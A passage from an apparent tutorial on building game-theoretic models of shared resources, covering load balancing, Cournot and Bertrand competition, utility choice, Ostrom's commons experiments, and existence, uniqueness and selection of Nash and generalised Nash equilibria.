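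Modellers often approximate a large population as a continuum in which every job chooses for itself. Ayesta, Brun and Prabhu (2011) explain in *Price of Anarchy in Non-Cooperative Load Balancing Games* that the solution is then a Wardrop equilibrium, in which all the servers in use perform equally well. In this example, the approximation is fairly accurate for a hundred dispatchers but poor for ten.

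Kishor and Niyogi prove that the pattern in the table is general. When servers are ranked by speed, those above some cut-off get at least as much load at equilibrium as at the optimum, and those below it get at most as much. Every server used at equilibrium is also used at the optimum, but the optimum may use others as well. The loss can be very small. In one of their examples, with server speeds of 8.5 and 0.6, two users send nothing to the slow server at equilibrium, and the cost is only 0.4 per cent above the minimum.

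The ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost can also grow without limit. Their proof uses one server of speed 1 and m - 1 slow ones of speed 1/m^2, with a load 1/(2m) short of total capacity. With very many equal users, all the servers end up with the same small spare capacity, which leaves the fast one badly congested. The equilibrium cost is about 3.3 times the minimum for m = 10 and about 29 times for m = 100. Kishor and Niyogi call this ratio the price of anarchy, so in their usage a higher value is worse. The figures for the link have the optimum in the numerator, so they should be compared with the inverses of these ratios, about 0.30 and 0.03.

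Such losses need many players as well as many servers. Ayesta and colleagues show that with K dispatchers the cost is at most √K times the minimum, however many servers there are, so with two dispatchers it is at most about 1.41 times the minimum. For a given total load, the worst case is when the dispatchers have equal traffic, since a single dispatcher with all the traffic would reach the optimum. For systems with two classes of server, *On the Efficiency of Non-Cooperative Load Balancing* reports results close to the optimum in most cases. The worst case arises only when the slow servers are infinitely more numerous and infinitely slower than the fast ones. Kishor and Niyogi's construction moves towards this extreme, so their theorem shows what is possible but is a poor guide to how an ordinary server farm will perform.

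### Discrete and continuous choices

A player's strategy set can be a short list or a continuous range. For instance, a transmitter may only switch on or off, or it may transmit at any power up to a maximum. The type of strategy set can change how many equilibria the game has and which players do well in them.

Suppose the equipment on the two-user link offers only the rates 0.25 and 0.45. If both users send at 0.25, each gets a utility of 0.125, and either could get 0.135 by switching alone to 0.45. If both send at 0.45, each gets 0.045, and either could get 0.075 by dropping alone to 0.25. Without randomising, there are therefore two equilibria, depending on which user sends at the higher rate. That user gets 0.135 and the other gets 0.075, whereas continuous rates gave a single equilibrium with equal shares.

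*Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior* (2015) reports the same contrast in a routing problem. Earlier work had found a unique equilibrium when players could split their traffic between routes. If they cannot, there may be several equilibria, some of them asymmetric even though the players are alike.

The modeller therefore needs to know the smallest amount a player can move. In the server example, if two dispatchers each had to send their whole load of 1.5 to one server, neither could use the slow server, whose speed is only 1, and the mean response time would be 1.000 instead of 0.839. Kishor and Niyogi's continuous fractions suit streams of many small jobs, which a dispatcher can route one at a time.

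### Quantities, prices and bids

When players could set any of several variables, the modeller also has to know which one they set. For example, two firms might sell the same product, which costs 10 per unit to make and has a market price of 100 - Q when they sell Q units in total.

In Cournot's 1838 model, each firm sets a quantity. As with the two phone makers earlier, each produces a third of the total output at which profits would vanish. That total is 90 here, so each firm produces 30, the price is 40, and each firm earns 900.

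In Bertrand's 1883 alternative, each firm sets a price. Buyers go to the cheaper firm and divide equally if the prices match. If both charge 40, each still sells 30 units and earns 900. But a firm that cut its price to 39 would sell 61 units and earn 1,769. Either firm can gain by slightly undercutting any shared price above 10, so at equilibrium both charge 10, sell 90 units in total and earn nothing. A single firm that controlled the whole market would charge 55 and earn 2,025.

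The buyers, costs and firms are the same in both models, but holding the other player's strategy fixed means something different in each. A firm in Cournot's model assumes that its rival will go on selling 30 units at whatever price they fetch. In Bertrand's model, it assumes that its rival will go on charging 40, so it expects to win all of the rival's customers by charging slightly less. The variable each player controls should be the one it commits to before it sees the result. A farmer who has planted a crop has set a quantity, while a shop with a printed price list and plenty of stock has set a price. Bertrand's result also requires each firm to be able to serve the whole market.

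The variable even affects whether merging pays. Davidson and Mukherjee recall that when a fixed number of firms set prices for products that differ somewhat, merging always helps the firms that merge, though it helps the outsiders more. For example, let three sellers without costs each sell

q_i = 1 - 2p_i + (p_j + p_k)/2,

where p_j and p_k are the other two prices. Each charges 1/3 and earns about 0.222. If two of them merge, they raise their prices to about 0.391 and the outsider follows to 0.348. The merged sellers then earn about 0.230 each and the outsider 0.242. An outsider that sets prices responds to a merger by raising its own price, which helps the merged firms. On the link, the outsider responded by sending more, which hurt them.

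When users bid for a resource, each player's strategy is its bid. Its share results from all the players' bids, so the share belongs in the utility. Suppose an operator divides a link in proportion to what users bid. If user 1 bids 1 and user 2 bids 3, they get a quarter and three quarters of the capacity. If user 2 then lowers its bid to 1, user 1's share rises to a half, although user 1 has not changed its bid.

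### Plans and what they may depend on

Rasmusen distinguishes an action, which is a single choice, from a strategy, which is a rule that picks an action for every situation the player may face, given what the player knows. In his dry-cleaning example, a new firm decides whether to enter the market, and an old firm then charges a high or low price. The old firm has two actions but four strategies: always high, always low, low only after entry, and high only after entry.

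The extra strategies can create extra equilibria. In a normal economy, the new firm earns $100,000 if it enters and the price is high, loses $100,000 if it enters and the price is low, and earns nothing if it stays out. The old firm earns $100,000 at a high price or loses $50,000 at a low price if the new firm enters, and earns $300,000 or $50,000 respectively if it doesn't, so the high price is better in both cases. If the old firm had to set its price without seeing whether the new firm had entered, the only equilibrium would be entry at a high price.

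Once the old firm can respond, it can plan to charge the low price only if the new firm enters. The new firm's best response is to stay out, and the old firm gets 300, so neither gains by changing its strategy alone. This equilibrium depends on a threat that the old firm would regret carrying out, because charging the low price after entry leaves it 150 worse off than charging the high one. To rule out such threats, modellers need a stricter condition than Nash's, one that requires each player's plan to be optimal in every situation that could arise.

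The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of periods. Suppose each user of the two-user link picks one of two rates in each of three periods and sees everything that both users did before. There is 1 possible history before the first period, 4 before the second and 16 before the third, which makes 21 in total. A strategy specifies a rate for each history, so each user has 2^21 strategies, or about two million. Modellers usually restrict the set, say to constant rates or to rules that react only to the previous period. An equilibrium of the restricted game may no longer be an equilibrium if a player can use a rule that the modeller left out.

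### Private information

Often a player knows something that the others do not, such as how much capacity it needs. Its strategy is then a function from what it knows to what it does, and the game is Bayesian. *A Resource Allocation Game and its Equilibrium Strategies* (Lee, 2026) analyses a game of this kind in which two players request parts of a stock of c units. Each player's demand is random, and a player sees its own demand but knows only the probabilities of the other's.

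A controller grants the smaller request first, and grants the larger one only if enough of the resource is left to meet it in full. If a player with demand v requests x and succeeds, its payoff is the smaller of x and v, minus a penalty for making the request. If the request fails, the penalty still applies. The controller is not a player, because it only follows this rule and has no objective of its own. Demands are random, so each player's strategy is only a function s, which gives a request s(v) for every possible demand v.

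Any request up to c/2 is safe. Either it is the smaller one, or the other player has asked for even less and at least half of the stock remains. A larger request x succeeds if the other player asks for more than x, or for no more than c - x. (The controller breaks ties at random.)

A player can do better by asking for less than it needs. Suppose there are 10 units, the other player asks for 3, 5 or 8 with equal probability, and requests have no cost. A player who needs 7 units and asks for all of them succeeds in two cases out of three, and so receives about 4.7 units on average. Asking for 5 always succeeds, so the player receives 5.

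Lee finds equilibria of this kind, in which players request their full demand up to some level and a fixed amount above it. They may request their full demand again when it is large enough to make the gamble worthwhile. In one numerical equilibrium, both players cap their requests at about 1.17. One keeps to that cap, while the other requests its full demand again once it passes about 1.23, then caps its request at about 1.44. With many players, Lee approximates the effect of the others' requests with a normal distribution. Some equilibrium strategies then include ranges where the request rises with demand but does not match it.

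The function has to cover demands that the player does not have, because its rival does not know which demand it has. A player with a demand of 7 knows its own demand, but the rival has to work out its best response to the requests the player would make at every possible demand.

### Errors to look for

A modeller can easily make the mistake of giving a player a variable it cannot set. Because the two users of the link are alike, a modeller might write x for both rates from the start and maximise x(1 - 2x). This gives 1/4, which is the best equal split but not an equilibrium, because the calculation lets each user change the other's rate along with its own. To find the equilibrium, the modeller must differentiate with the other's rate held constant and only then set the rates equal, which gives 1/3. The same error occurs in Lee's game if the modeller lets players choose how much they receive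 instead of how much they request. A modeller can check a variable by asking whether the player could change it while everyone else left theirs alone.

Counting proxies as players exaggerates the conflict. If one firm owns all ten dispatchers in the server example, a model with ten players predicts a mean response time of 0.910, although the firm could reach 0.833. Treating independent parties as one player understates the conflict. A model that combined three separate users of the link into one player would predict total traffic of 1/2 instead of 3/4.

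A player's strategy can depend only on what that player can observe. In the earlier example of two users who had data only half the time, neither can use a rule such as "send 1/2 if the other is idle", and a model that allowed it would overstate the welfare they can reach.

A strategy set can also be too small. If the model lets owners of factory-set devices choose only the factory rate, the factory profile is automatically an equilibrium, no matter how much an owner would gain by changing the setting.

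## Choosing the utility of each player

After listing the players and their strategy sets, the modeller gives each player a utility. This either describes what an independent player already wants or is an instruction that a designer writes into a machine. The notation is the same in both cases, but evidence about the player can show that a description is false, while an assigned utility can only suit the designer's purpose well or badly. To describe a player, the modeller has to start from facts about it, such as what its owner pays for or complains about.

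### Rate, delay and payment

The simplest utility for a user of the shared link is the sending rate, u_i = x_i, which assumes that the user does not care whether the traffic arrives. Such a user sends at the maximum rate of 1 whatever the others do, so there are no cross effects and no game. Most users care about how much of their traffic arrives. If 1 - S is the fraction that arrives, the delivered rate is x_i(1 - S), which is the utility used for the link so far.

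The same formula can describe a user who cares about delay. If the link behaves like a server in the dispatcher example, with speed 1 and load S, its delay is 1/(1 - S). A user's rate divided by this delay is then x_i(1 - S), as before.

Delay alone makes sense as a cost when the amount of traffic is fixed, as it was for the dispatchers, who had to send every job somewhere. A user who could choose its rate and cared only about delay would send nothing. The modeller therefore has to include a benefit from sending and decide how much delay it is worth. Suppose

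u_i = x_i - d/(1 - S),

where d is the amount of rate the user would give up to avoid one unit of delay. The derivative with respect to x_i is 1 - d/(1 - S)^2, which is zero at S = 1 - √d. If d = 1/4, the total is 1/2, but nothing determines who sends it. Every split of 1/2 is an equilibrium, including (1/2, 0), whereas dividing rate by delay gave only (1/3, 1/3). "The user wants a high rate and a low delay" fits both formulas, so it is too vague to define a utility.

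With a logarithmic utility, every doubling of the rate is worth the same, so going from 1 to 2 megabits per second is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. If u_i = log(x_i(1 - S)), the best response to a known t is still (1 - t)/2, because the logarithm rises whenever the delivered rate rises. The choice of utility does affect behaviour when t is uncertain, for example when the other user sends 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. A user who maximises its average delivered rate then sends 3/8, while one who maximises the average logarithm sends about 0.305. The second user is more cautious, and gets about 0.060 instead of 0.047 when the other user sends 1/2, but 0.212 instead of 0.234 when it has the link to itself.

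Defining utility as benefit minus payment measures both in money and assumes that an extra unit of money matters equally however much the user has already spent. The shape of the benefit determines how the user reacts to a price p per unit of traffic. If each unit is worth a constant v, the user sends as much as it can when p is below v and nothing when p is above v. If the benefit is w log x_i, the best rate is w/p, as long as this is within the user's limit, and the user spends w at any such price.

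Payments also make welfare harder to measure. When the link's operator charges 0.2 per unit, the two users' utilities add up to about 0.142, compared with 0.222 when sending is free. But the operator collects about 0.107, which brings the total to 0.249, almost the maximum of 0.25. If the operator is not a player in the model, the sum of the players' utilities omits this revenue, so a charge that reduces waste appears to lower welfare.

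Other applications need other measures. Wireless engineers often use the number of bits delivered per joule. In their signal-processing tutorial, Bacci and colleagues mention radars that compete to lower their probabilities of false alarm and missed detection. They add that one player can have several objectives. To combine these into a single number, the modeller has to find out how the player trades one objective against another.

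### Changes that leave best responses alone

Two utilities can look different and still produce the same behaviour. Write x_-i for the strategies of everyone except player i, and let

v_i = a u_i + c(x_-i),

where a is a positive constant and c is any function of the others' strategies. For any two strategies y and z of player i,

v_i(y, x_-i) - v_i(z, x_-i) = a[u_i(y, x_-i) - u_i(z, x_-i)].

The term c cancels because it is the same whether player i chooses y or z. Since a is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so v_i and u_i rank player i's strategies in the same order and have the same best responses. If every player's utility changes this way, each with its own a and c, the equilibria also stay the same. The argument also covers mixed strategies, because averaging both sides over the same probabilities preserves the equation.

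Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves a converse for finite games. He considers changes that replace each payoff with a function of that payoff alone, where the function may differ between players and between outcomes. Of these, only the changes described earlier preserve the best responses in every game. Tewolde lets players randomise, and taking the logarithm of payoffs can change the best response to an opponent who does, so the logarithm is not a counterexample.

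### What the same changes do to welfare

On the shared link with two users, subtract x_j/2 from u_i, so that

v_i = x_i(1 - S) - x_j/2.

This could describe a user who owns a relay that uses energy to forward the other user's packets. User i cannot change x_j, so its best response is still (1 - x_j)/2 and the equilibrium is still 1/3 each. But each user now gets 1/9 - 1/6 = -1/18, so welfare is -1/9 and both users do worse than if neither sent anything. When the users send S in total, welfare is S(1 - S) - S/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/16 at S = 1/4. The price of anarchy is then -16/9, which is no longer meaningful as a ratio.

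The added term can also make an equilibrium look optimal. If the modeller adds x_j/3 to u_i instead, welfare is S(1 - S) + S/3, which peaks at S = 2/3, the equilibrium total, so the price of anarchy is 1. The users send 1/3 each in all three versions, so observing their traffic cannot show which version is right. To judge welfare, the modeller needs other evidence of how each user affects the other, such as complaints or measurements of the relay's battery.

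Multiplying one user's utility by a constant also changes the sum of utilities. If u_1 becomes ten times as large, perhaps because someone has changed its unit, the equilibrium remains at 1/3 each. Before the change, every way of splitting a total of 1/2 between the users gave the same welfare. Afterwards, welfare is highest at (1/2, 0), where user 2 gets nothing.

| Change to a player's utility | Equilibria | Pareto optimal profiles | Profile with the highest sum |
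|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | Same | Same | Can change |
| Take the logarithm | Same if nobody randomises | Same | Can change |
| Add a term in the others' strategies | Same | Can change | Can change |

To find an equilibrium, the modeller only compares utilities of the same player, so user 1's utility can be in euros and user 2's in megabits. Adding the users' utilities requires a common unit, because a gain of 1 to one user then offsets a loss of 1 to another. Money can be that unit if the modeller assumes that it matters equally to everyone.

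The price of anarchy also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 1 to both users' original utilities changes neither the equilibrium nor the best profiles, but it raises the ratio from 0.89 to 0.99. The ratio is therefore informative only if zero utility has a definite meaning, such as getting no service.

Adding logarithms of utilities avoids the problem of units, since multiplying u_1 by 10 only adds a constant to the total. On the link, this sum is highest at (1/4, 1/4), so maximising it also gives a Pareto optimal profile. The sum still needs a meaningful zero, and choosing it is a judgement about fairness that cannot be derived from the utilities.

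### Splitting a game into three parts

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows that every finite game is the sum of three simpler games. The non-strategic part contains the payoffs to each player that depend only on the others' choices. The potential part contains incentives that fit a single potential function, as if the players had a common interest. The harmonic part contains incentives that lead players to change their choices in a cycle, as between a transmitter and a jammer.

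Suppose two users each choose a low or a high rate. User 1 does relatively well when their choices differ, and user 2 does relatively well when they match, but both have a strong reason to choose the high rate. Each pair of numbers below gives user 1's payoff and then user 2's.

| User 1, user 2 | Whole game | Non-strategic | Potential | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 6, 8 | 9, 9 | -2, -2 | -1, 1 |
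| Low, high | 2, 10 | 3, 9 | -2, 2 | 1, -1 |
| High, low | 12, 0 | 9, 3 | 2, -2 | 1, -1 |
| High, high | 4, 6 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | -1, 1 |

The non-strategic part is the player's average payoff across their own two choices, with the other user's choice held fixed. If user 2 chooses low, user 1 gets 6 or 12, so the average is 9. If user 2 chooses high, the average is 3.

The rest comes from the gains that each player makes by switching while the other's choice stays the same. These gains can be added up around the four profiles, starting at (low, low). User 1 gains 6 by switching to high, and user 2 then gains 6 by doing the same. User 1 then loses 2 by going back to low, and user 2 loses 2 by following. The total is 8. With a potential function it would be zero, because the function would return to its starting value. The harmonic part spreads the 8 evenly over the four moves, 2 for each. Subtracting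 this part leaves gains of 4, 4, -4 and -4, which add up to zero and fit a potential function that equals 0 at (low, low), 4 when one user chooses high and 8 when both do.

High is the better choice for each user whatever the other does, so high, high is the only equilibrium. Both users would prefer low, low, where they get 6 and 8 instead of 4 and 6. Without the non-strategic part, they would prefer high, high, because the payoffs would be 1 and 3 there and -3 and -1 at low, low. In this game, the equilibrium is bad for the users only because of the non-strategic part, which has no influence on what they do. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the non-strategic part of a finite game can make its Pareto optimal profiles coincide with the equilibria in which no player randomises, if it has any such equilibria.

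On its own, the harmonic part has no pure-strategy equilibrium here, only one in which both users choose by tossing a fair coin. Removing it changes each payoff by at most 1, so at an equilibrium of the game formed by the other two parts, neither user could gain more than 2 by switching strategy in the full game.

The split depends on how the modeller lists the strategies. If user 1's high rate were listed twice under different names, the user's average payoff against low would be 10 instead of 9, even though the available rates were the same. *Decomposition of games* (2019) examines how the split interacts with changes to a game, and concludes that a whole class of decompositions is needed if the result is to be the same whether the game is transformed before or after it is split.

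### Whether people maximise the written payoff

Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker tested these models in laboratory experiments on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, where one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep anyone out. In each round, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment that paid 5 cents per token and a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group invested more. They chose privately and afterwards saw only the group's total.

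At the equilibrium, each of the eight people puts 8 tokens into the resource, 64 in all, while the group earns most with a total of 36. This is the same game as the shared link with eight users and a capacity of 72 tokens, where each user takes a ninth of the capacity at the equilibrium and the best total is half of it. The link formula therefore predicts that the group's gain over the safe investment will be 32/81, or about 40 per cent, of the largest possible gain.

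Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports that groups with 10 tokens per person achieved 37 per cent on average, close to the predicted level. Groups with 25 tokens per person achieved -3 per cent, although the larger endowment does not change the equilibrium. They approached the predicted level only in later rounds.

Even where the total was close to the equilibrium, individuals rarely invested 8 tokens. Investment rose until the return dropped sharply, then fell, then rose again. Many subjects said they invested more when the last round's return was above 5 cents and less when it was below. This rule ignores the effect of a person's own tokens on the return. It pushes the total towards 72, where the resource pays no more than the safe investment and the whole gain disappears. Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) set out to test this prediction, which came from earlier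 economic work on fisheries. The average of -3 per cent is much closer to this prediction than to the equilibrium.

Peter Deadman later programmed artificial agents with similar rules of thumb, and according to Ostrom they reproduced the pulsing and the gap between the two endowments. She also reports that Rocco and Warglien replicated the experiments with human subjects and found very similar results. A version with more than 200 forest users in rural Colombia also produced results that broadly agreed with the student experiments.

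The predictions failed badly once people could talk. In some sessions the group met face to face before each round, though nobody could enforce what it agreed. In others, people could pay a fee to fine someone else. Standard theory predicts that neither option changes anything, because promises are not binding and punishing others costs money.

| Conditions | Tokens each | Share of the maximum gain | Broken agreements |
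|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 10 | 37% | |
| No discussion | 25 | -3% | |
| Discussion before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without discussion | 25 | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the improvement | |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
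| Groups that made no such agreement | 25 | 56% | 42% |

The last two rows come from only six groups, four of which adopted fines. The groups chose whether to adopt them, so those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. The evidence for the effect of discussion is stronger, because the same people first played ten rounds without it. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman, Schott and Zhang, 2014) describes a major thesis of the original work as being that discussion may be enough to manage a commons efficiently without a regulator.

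One reply is that people do maximise a utility, but that it includes what others get. Suppose each of n users of the link maximises its own payoff plus α times the sum of everyone else's. At the symmetric equilibrium, each sends

x = 1/(n + 1 + α(n - 1)).

For eight users, α = 1 gives a total of 1/2, the best result for the group. But without discussion, groups with 10 tokens per person did slightly worse than selfish players would, and groups with 25 did far worse, so generosity cannot explain those rounds. With α = -1/7, each user maximises the difference between its own payoff and the average of the others'. The total is then 1 and the gain is zero, which is close to the average gain with 25 tokens. The same group would therefore need a negative α before a discussion and a positive one afterwards, although its payoffs had not changed. A modeller who picks a new α for each condition can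 fit almost any result, so a fair test would estimate α in one condition and use it to predict another.

Another reply is that people need time to learn. The later rounds with 25 tokens support this, but the pulsing does not, because individuals never settled on a steady choice.

Repeated play offers a third explanation. People who meet again can reward restraint, so their utility depends on more than the payoff from one round. On the link with eight users, each gets 1/32 per round by sharing a total of 1/2 and 1/81 at the equilibrium, while a user who alone breaks the agreement gets about 0.079 in that round. If everyone threatens to return to the equilibrium forever after any breach, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when the chance of another round is always at least about 72 per cent. If everyone knows which round is the last, however, the threat fails in that round because no later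 round remains in which to punish, and it therefore fails in every earlier round too. Ostrom also found that people scolded or fined those who broke agreements, rather than abandoning the agreement forever, and that most offenders then went back to what they had promised.

When people choose privately and cannot talk, the written payoff can predict their total use fairly well, but it predicts individual choices poorly. If they can talk, the modeller should include the discussion and possible punishments in the game, and should not expect the one-round equilibrium to still hold.

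### Common errors

The most tempting error is to put the system's goal into a selfish user's utility. If every user of the link has the utility S(1 - S), any split of a total traffic of 1/2 is an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 1. The users then seem to need no regulation, but only because the modeller has assumed that they care about total welfare. If ten users actually maximise x_i(1 - S), total traffic would be 0.91 instead of the predicted 0.5, so measuring the traffic would reveal the mistake.

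| Error | Typical symptom |
|---|---|
| The system's goal appears in a selfish user's utility | The equilibrium is efficient, but real users take more than predicted |
| The utility includes a benefit but no cost or congestion | Every player chooses its upper limit, whatever the others do |
| The utility includes a cost but no benefit | Nobody uses the resource |
| The modeller adds utilities in different units | The best allocation changes when one player's unit changes |
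| The modeller counts payments as a loss to users but not as income to anyone | Every charge appears to lower welfare, even one that relieves congestion |
| The modeller replaces uncertain traffic with its average in a logarithmic utility | The predicted player ignores risk, and on the link sends 0.375 instead of 0.305 |

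## Checking that the game has an answer and that players can reach it

Players, strategy sets and utilities define a game in strategic form, but the game may have no equilibrium, several equilibria, or one that the players never reach. The modeller has to check for each of these problems before relying on the solution.

### Existence

A game has at least one equilibrium in which no player randomises if it meets three conditions. First, every strategy set is compact and convex, which for a single variable means a closed and bounded interval. Second, every utility is continuous. Third, every utility is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy, which for a single variable means that the utility never falls and then rises again as the player raises that variable while the other players' strategies stay fixed. In lecture notes for an MIT course on networks, Sadler names the theorem after Debreu,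 Glicksberg and Fan and states it for concave utilities, a special case of quasi-concave ones.

Under these conditions, each player's best responses form a convex set that changes without sudden gaps as the other players change their strategies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions whose values are sets, then guarantees that there is a strategy profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

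The shared link meets the conditions because each rate lies between 0 and 1, x_i(1 - S) is continuous, and its graph against x_i is a parabola with a single peak. Quasi-concavity also covers many utilities that are not concave. Bacci and colleagues give the example of energy-efficient wireless systems in their signal-processing tutorial, where a transmitter weighs performance against power. The transmitter's utility typically rises to a peak and then falls gradually, so it is quasi-concave but not concave.

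The earlier transmitter and jammer game fails this test. Suppose the transmitter gets 1 if they choose different channels, and the jammer gets 1 if they choose the same one. Each cell in the table gives the transmitter's utility, then the jammer's.

| | Jammer on A | Jammer on B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter on A | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Transmitter on B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If both are on A, the transmitter moves to B, the jammer follows, the transmitter returns to A, and the jammer follows again, so no cell is an equilibrium. Convexity fails because there is nothing halfway between channel A and channel B. Mixed strategies restore it by letting each player choose a probability, which can take any value from 0 to 1. If the transmitter picks A with probability p and the jammer picks A with probability q, the transmitter's expected utility is p(1 - q) + (1 - p)q, which is linear in p and therefore quasi-concave.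 The theorem now applies, and the equilibrium is the pair of fair coin tosses described earlier.

Convex strategy sets do not guarantee an equilibrium by themselves. Suppose the transmitter and the jammer choose frequencies x and y anywhere between 0 and 1. The transmitter's utility is (x - y)^2 and the jammer's is -(x - y)^2. The transmitter always prefers one end of the band, and the jammer always prefers the transmitter's frequency, so again no pair of frequencies is an equilibrium. This happens because the transmitter's utility falls as x approaches y and rises again on the other side.

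*Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) gives an example of a game with unbounded strategy sets and no equilibrium. One player's best response is to match the other, x = y, and the other's is to go one higher, y = x + 1. Both utilities are continuous and strictly concave, but no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. Capping both variables at 10 creates an equilibrium at (10, 10), and raising the cap to 50 moves it to (50, 50). When an equilibrium lies at the edge of a strategy set, the modeller should therefore check that the edge reflects a real limit.

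A game can also have an equilibrium without meeting the conditions. In Bertrand's price competition, a firm's profit jumps when it undercuts its rival, but an equilibrium still exists.

### Uniqueness

If the link fails completely once traffic reaches capacity, the game still meets all three conditions for the existence of an equilibrium, because each user's utility rises, then falls to zero and stays there. But the two-user game then has a second equilibrium in which nobody gets anything, as the first example showed, so predicting the outcome requires a stronger condition.

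Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, supplied one. Write g_i for the derivative of player i's utility with respect to its own strategy. Rosen's condition, for utilities that are concave in the player's own strategy, is that there are positive weights r_1, ..., r_n such that, for any two different profiles x and y,

r_1(x_1 - y_1)[g_1(y) - g_1(x)] + ... + r_n(x_n - y_n)[g_n(y) - g_n(x)] > 0.

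In words, when the players move from y to x, a further increase must on balance become worth less to those who raise their strategies and more to those who lower theirs. Each player's effect on its own marginal utility must outweigh the other players' effects on it.

This condition rules out two different equilibria. If x and y were both equilibria, no player at y could gain by moving a little towards its strategy in x, so (x_i - y_i)g_i(y) would be at most zero. Nor could any player at x gain by moving a little towards its strategy in y, so -(x_i - y_i)g_i(x) would also be at most zero. The weighted sum of these terms over all players would then be at most zero, which contradicts the condition.

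On the link, g_i = 1 - S - x_i. Let d_i = x_i - y_i be the change in user i's rate and D the change in the total. Then g_i(y) - g_i(x) = D + d_i. With all the weights equal to 1, the left-hand side is

d_1(D + d_1) + ... + d_n(D + d_n) = D^2 + d_1^2 + ... + d_n^2,

which is positive whenever any rate changes. The link therefore has exactly one equilibrium for any number of users.

A game can have many equilibria even if each utility is strictly concave in the player's own strategy. The earlier utility x_i - d/(1 - S), which trades rate against delay, is strictly concave in x_i, but with d = 1/4 every split of a total of 1/2 is an equilibrium. Its derivative in x_i depends only on S, so if one user sends more and another sends less by the same amount, no derivative changes and Rosen's sum is zero.

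The weights matter when one player affects the other much more than the reverse. Suppose g_1 = 4x_2 - x_1 and g_2 = 1 - x_2. Player 2 chooses 1 whatever player 1 does, so if the strategy sets are wide enough, player 1 chooses 4 and this is the only equilibrium. But with equal weights, Rosen's sum is d_1^2 - 4d_1d_2 + d_2^2, which is -2 when both strategies rise by 1. Giving player 2 a weight of 5 changes the last term to 5d_2^2, which makes the sum always positive. A modeller whose game fails with equal weights should try other weights before concluding that there may be several equilibria.

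### When the players share a hard limit

A user of the link can choose any rate from 0 to 1, whatever the others do, and congestion only reduces the benefit. Other resources have a hard limit. Suppose two users with utilities 2 log x_1 and log x_2 share a capacity of 1, and each can take only what the other leaves. The upper limit of user 1's strategy set is then 1 - x_2, and that of user 2's is 1 - x_1.

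Both users always want more. If they use the whole capacity and each has a positive share, neither can increase its share and neither wants to reduce it. Every such split, including (0.01, 0.99), is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player does as well as it can within the limits that the others' choices leave. According to Facchinei and Kanzow, Debreu introduced the idea in 1952 to prepare for his work with Arrow on the existence of market equilibria. A generalised Nash equilibrium exists under conditions like those above, provided that each player's set of available strategies is never empty and changes continuously with the others' choices.

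The number of equilibria depends on what the users want. In another example from Facchinei and Kanzow, user 1 wants 1 unit, user 2 wants 1/2, and each minimises the squared difference between its share and that target. Only splits that give user 1 at least 1/2 are equilibria. Otherwise, user 2 would have more than it wants and would give some back.

With so many equilibria, the outcome depends on history or the order of moves. For example, the users with logarithmic utilities might start at (0.3, 0.2). If user 1 reacts first, it takes everything left and they stay at (0.8, 0.2). If user 2 reacts first, they stay at (0.3, 0.7).

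One way to choose among the equilibria is to require both users to have the same shadow price for capacity. A user's shadow price is the rate at which its utility would rise with more capacity, which is 2/x_1 for user 1 and 1/x_2 for user 2. Setting both equal to λ gives x_1 = 2/λ and x_2 = 1/λ. These add up to 1 when λ = 3, which gives the equilibrium (2/3, 1/3).

| Split | User 1's shadow price | User 2's shadow price | r_2/r_1 |
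|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 2/3) | 6.00 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 2.22 | 10.00 | 0.22 |

Rosen's normalised equilibrium generalises this choice. The modeller fixes a positive weight r_i for each player and looks for an equilibrium at which r_i times the shadow price is the same for all players. The last column shows the ratio of weights that selects each split. Equal weights give the common price, which many authors call the variational equilibrium. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states that, for given weights, a normalised equilibrium is unique if the weighted derivatives satisfy a condition like the one in the previous section. When players share a limit, Rosen's uniqueness result therefore covers only the normalised equilibrium for those weights, and other generalised equilibria can still exist.

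*Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes the common-price solution as such a de facto standard that many works assume it without mentioning it.

The assumption affects how much each user gets. Rewriting user 1's utility as log x_1 leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, as any positive rescaling does. But the common price now selects (1/2, 1/2), so user 1 loses a sixth of the capacity because of a change in units. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, find the same effect with two identical electric cars sharing a limited charging supply. The common price gives each car 0.5. Multiplying one car's cost by 3 leaves the equilibria unchanged, but the common price then gives that car about 0.659 and the other 0.341.

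Hall and colleagues argue that equal prices are meaningful only if a unit of one player's utility is worth as much as a unit of another's, although engineers often defend the common price as fair because it is the same for everybody. They also prove that, when each player's cost depends only on its own strategy, the common price selects the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. In the capacity example, it selects (2/3, 1/3), the split that maximises 2 log x_1 + log x_2. This may be a good reason to use the common price if utilities are in money and money matters equally to everyone. However, if players report their own utilities, they can gain by exaggerating.

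Hall and colleagues propose choosing a fairness measure openly and then finding the equilibrium that does best on it. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over a stated fallback. If the fallback guarantees each user 1/4 of the capacity, the product is 2 log(4x_1) × log(4x_2). The factor of 2 multiplies every split's score equally, so the best split is (1/2, 1/2) with either version of user 1's utility. The result still depends on the fallback, which somebody has to choose.

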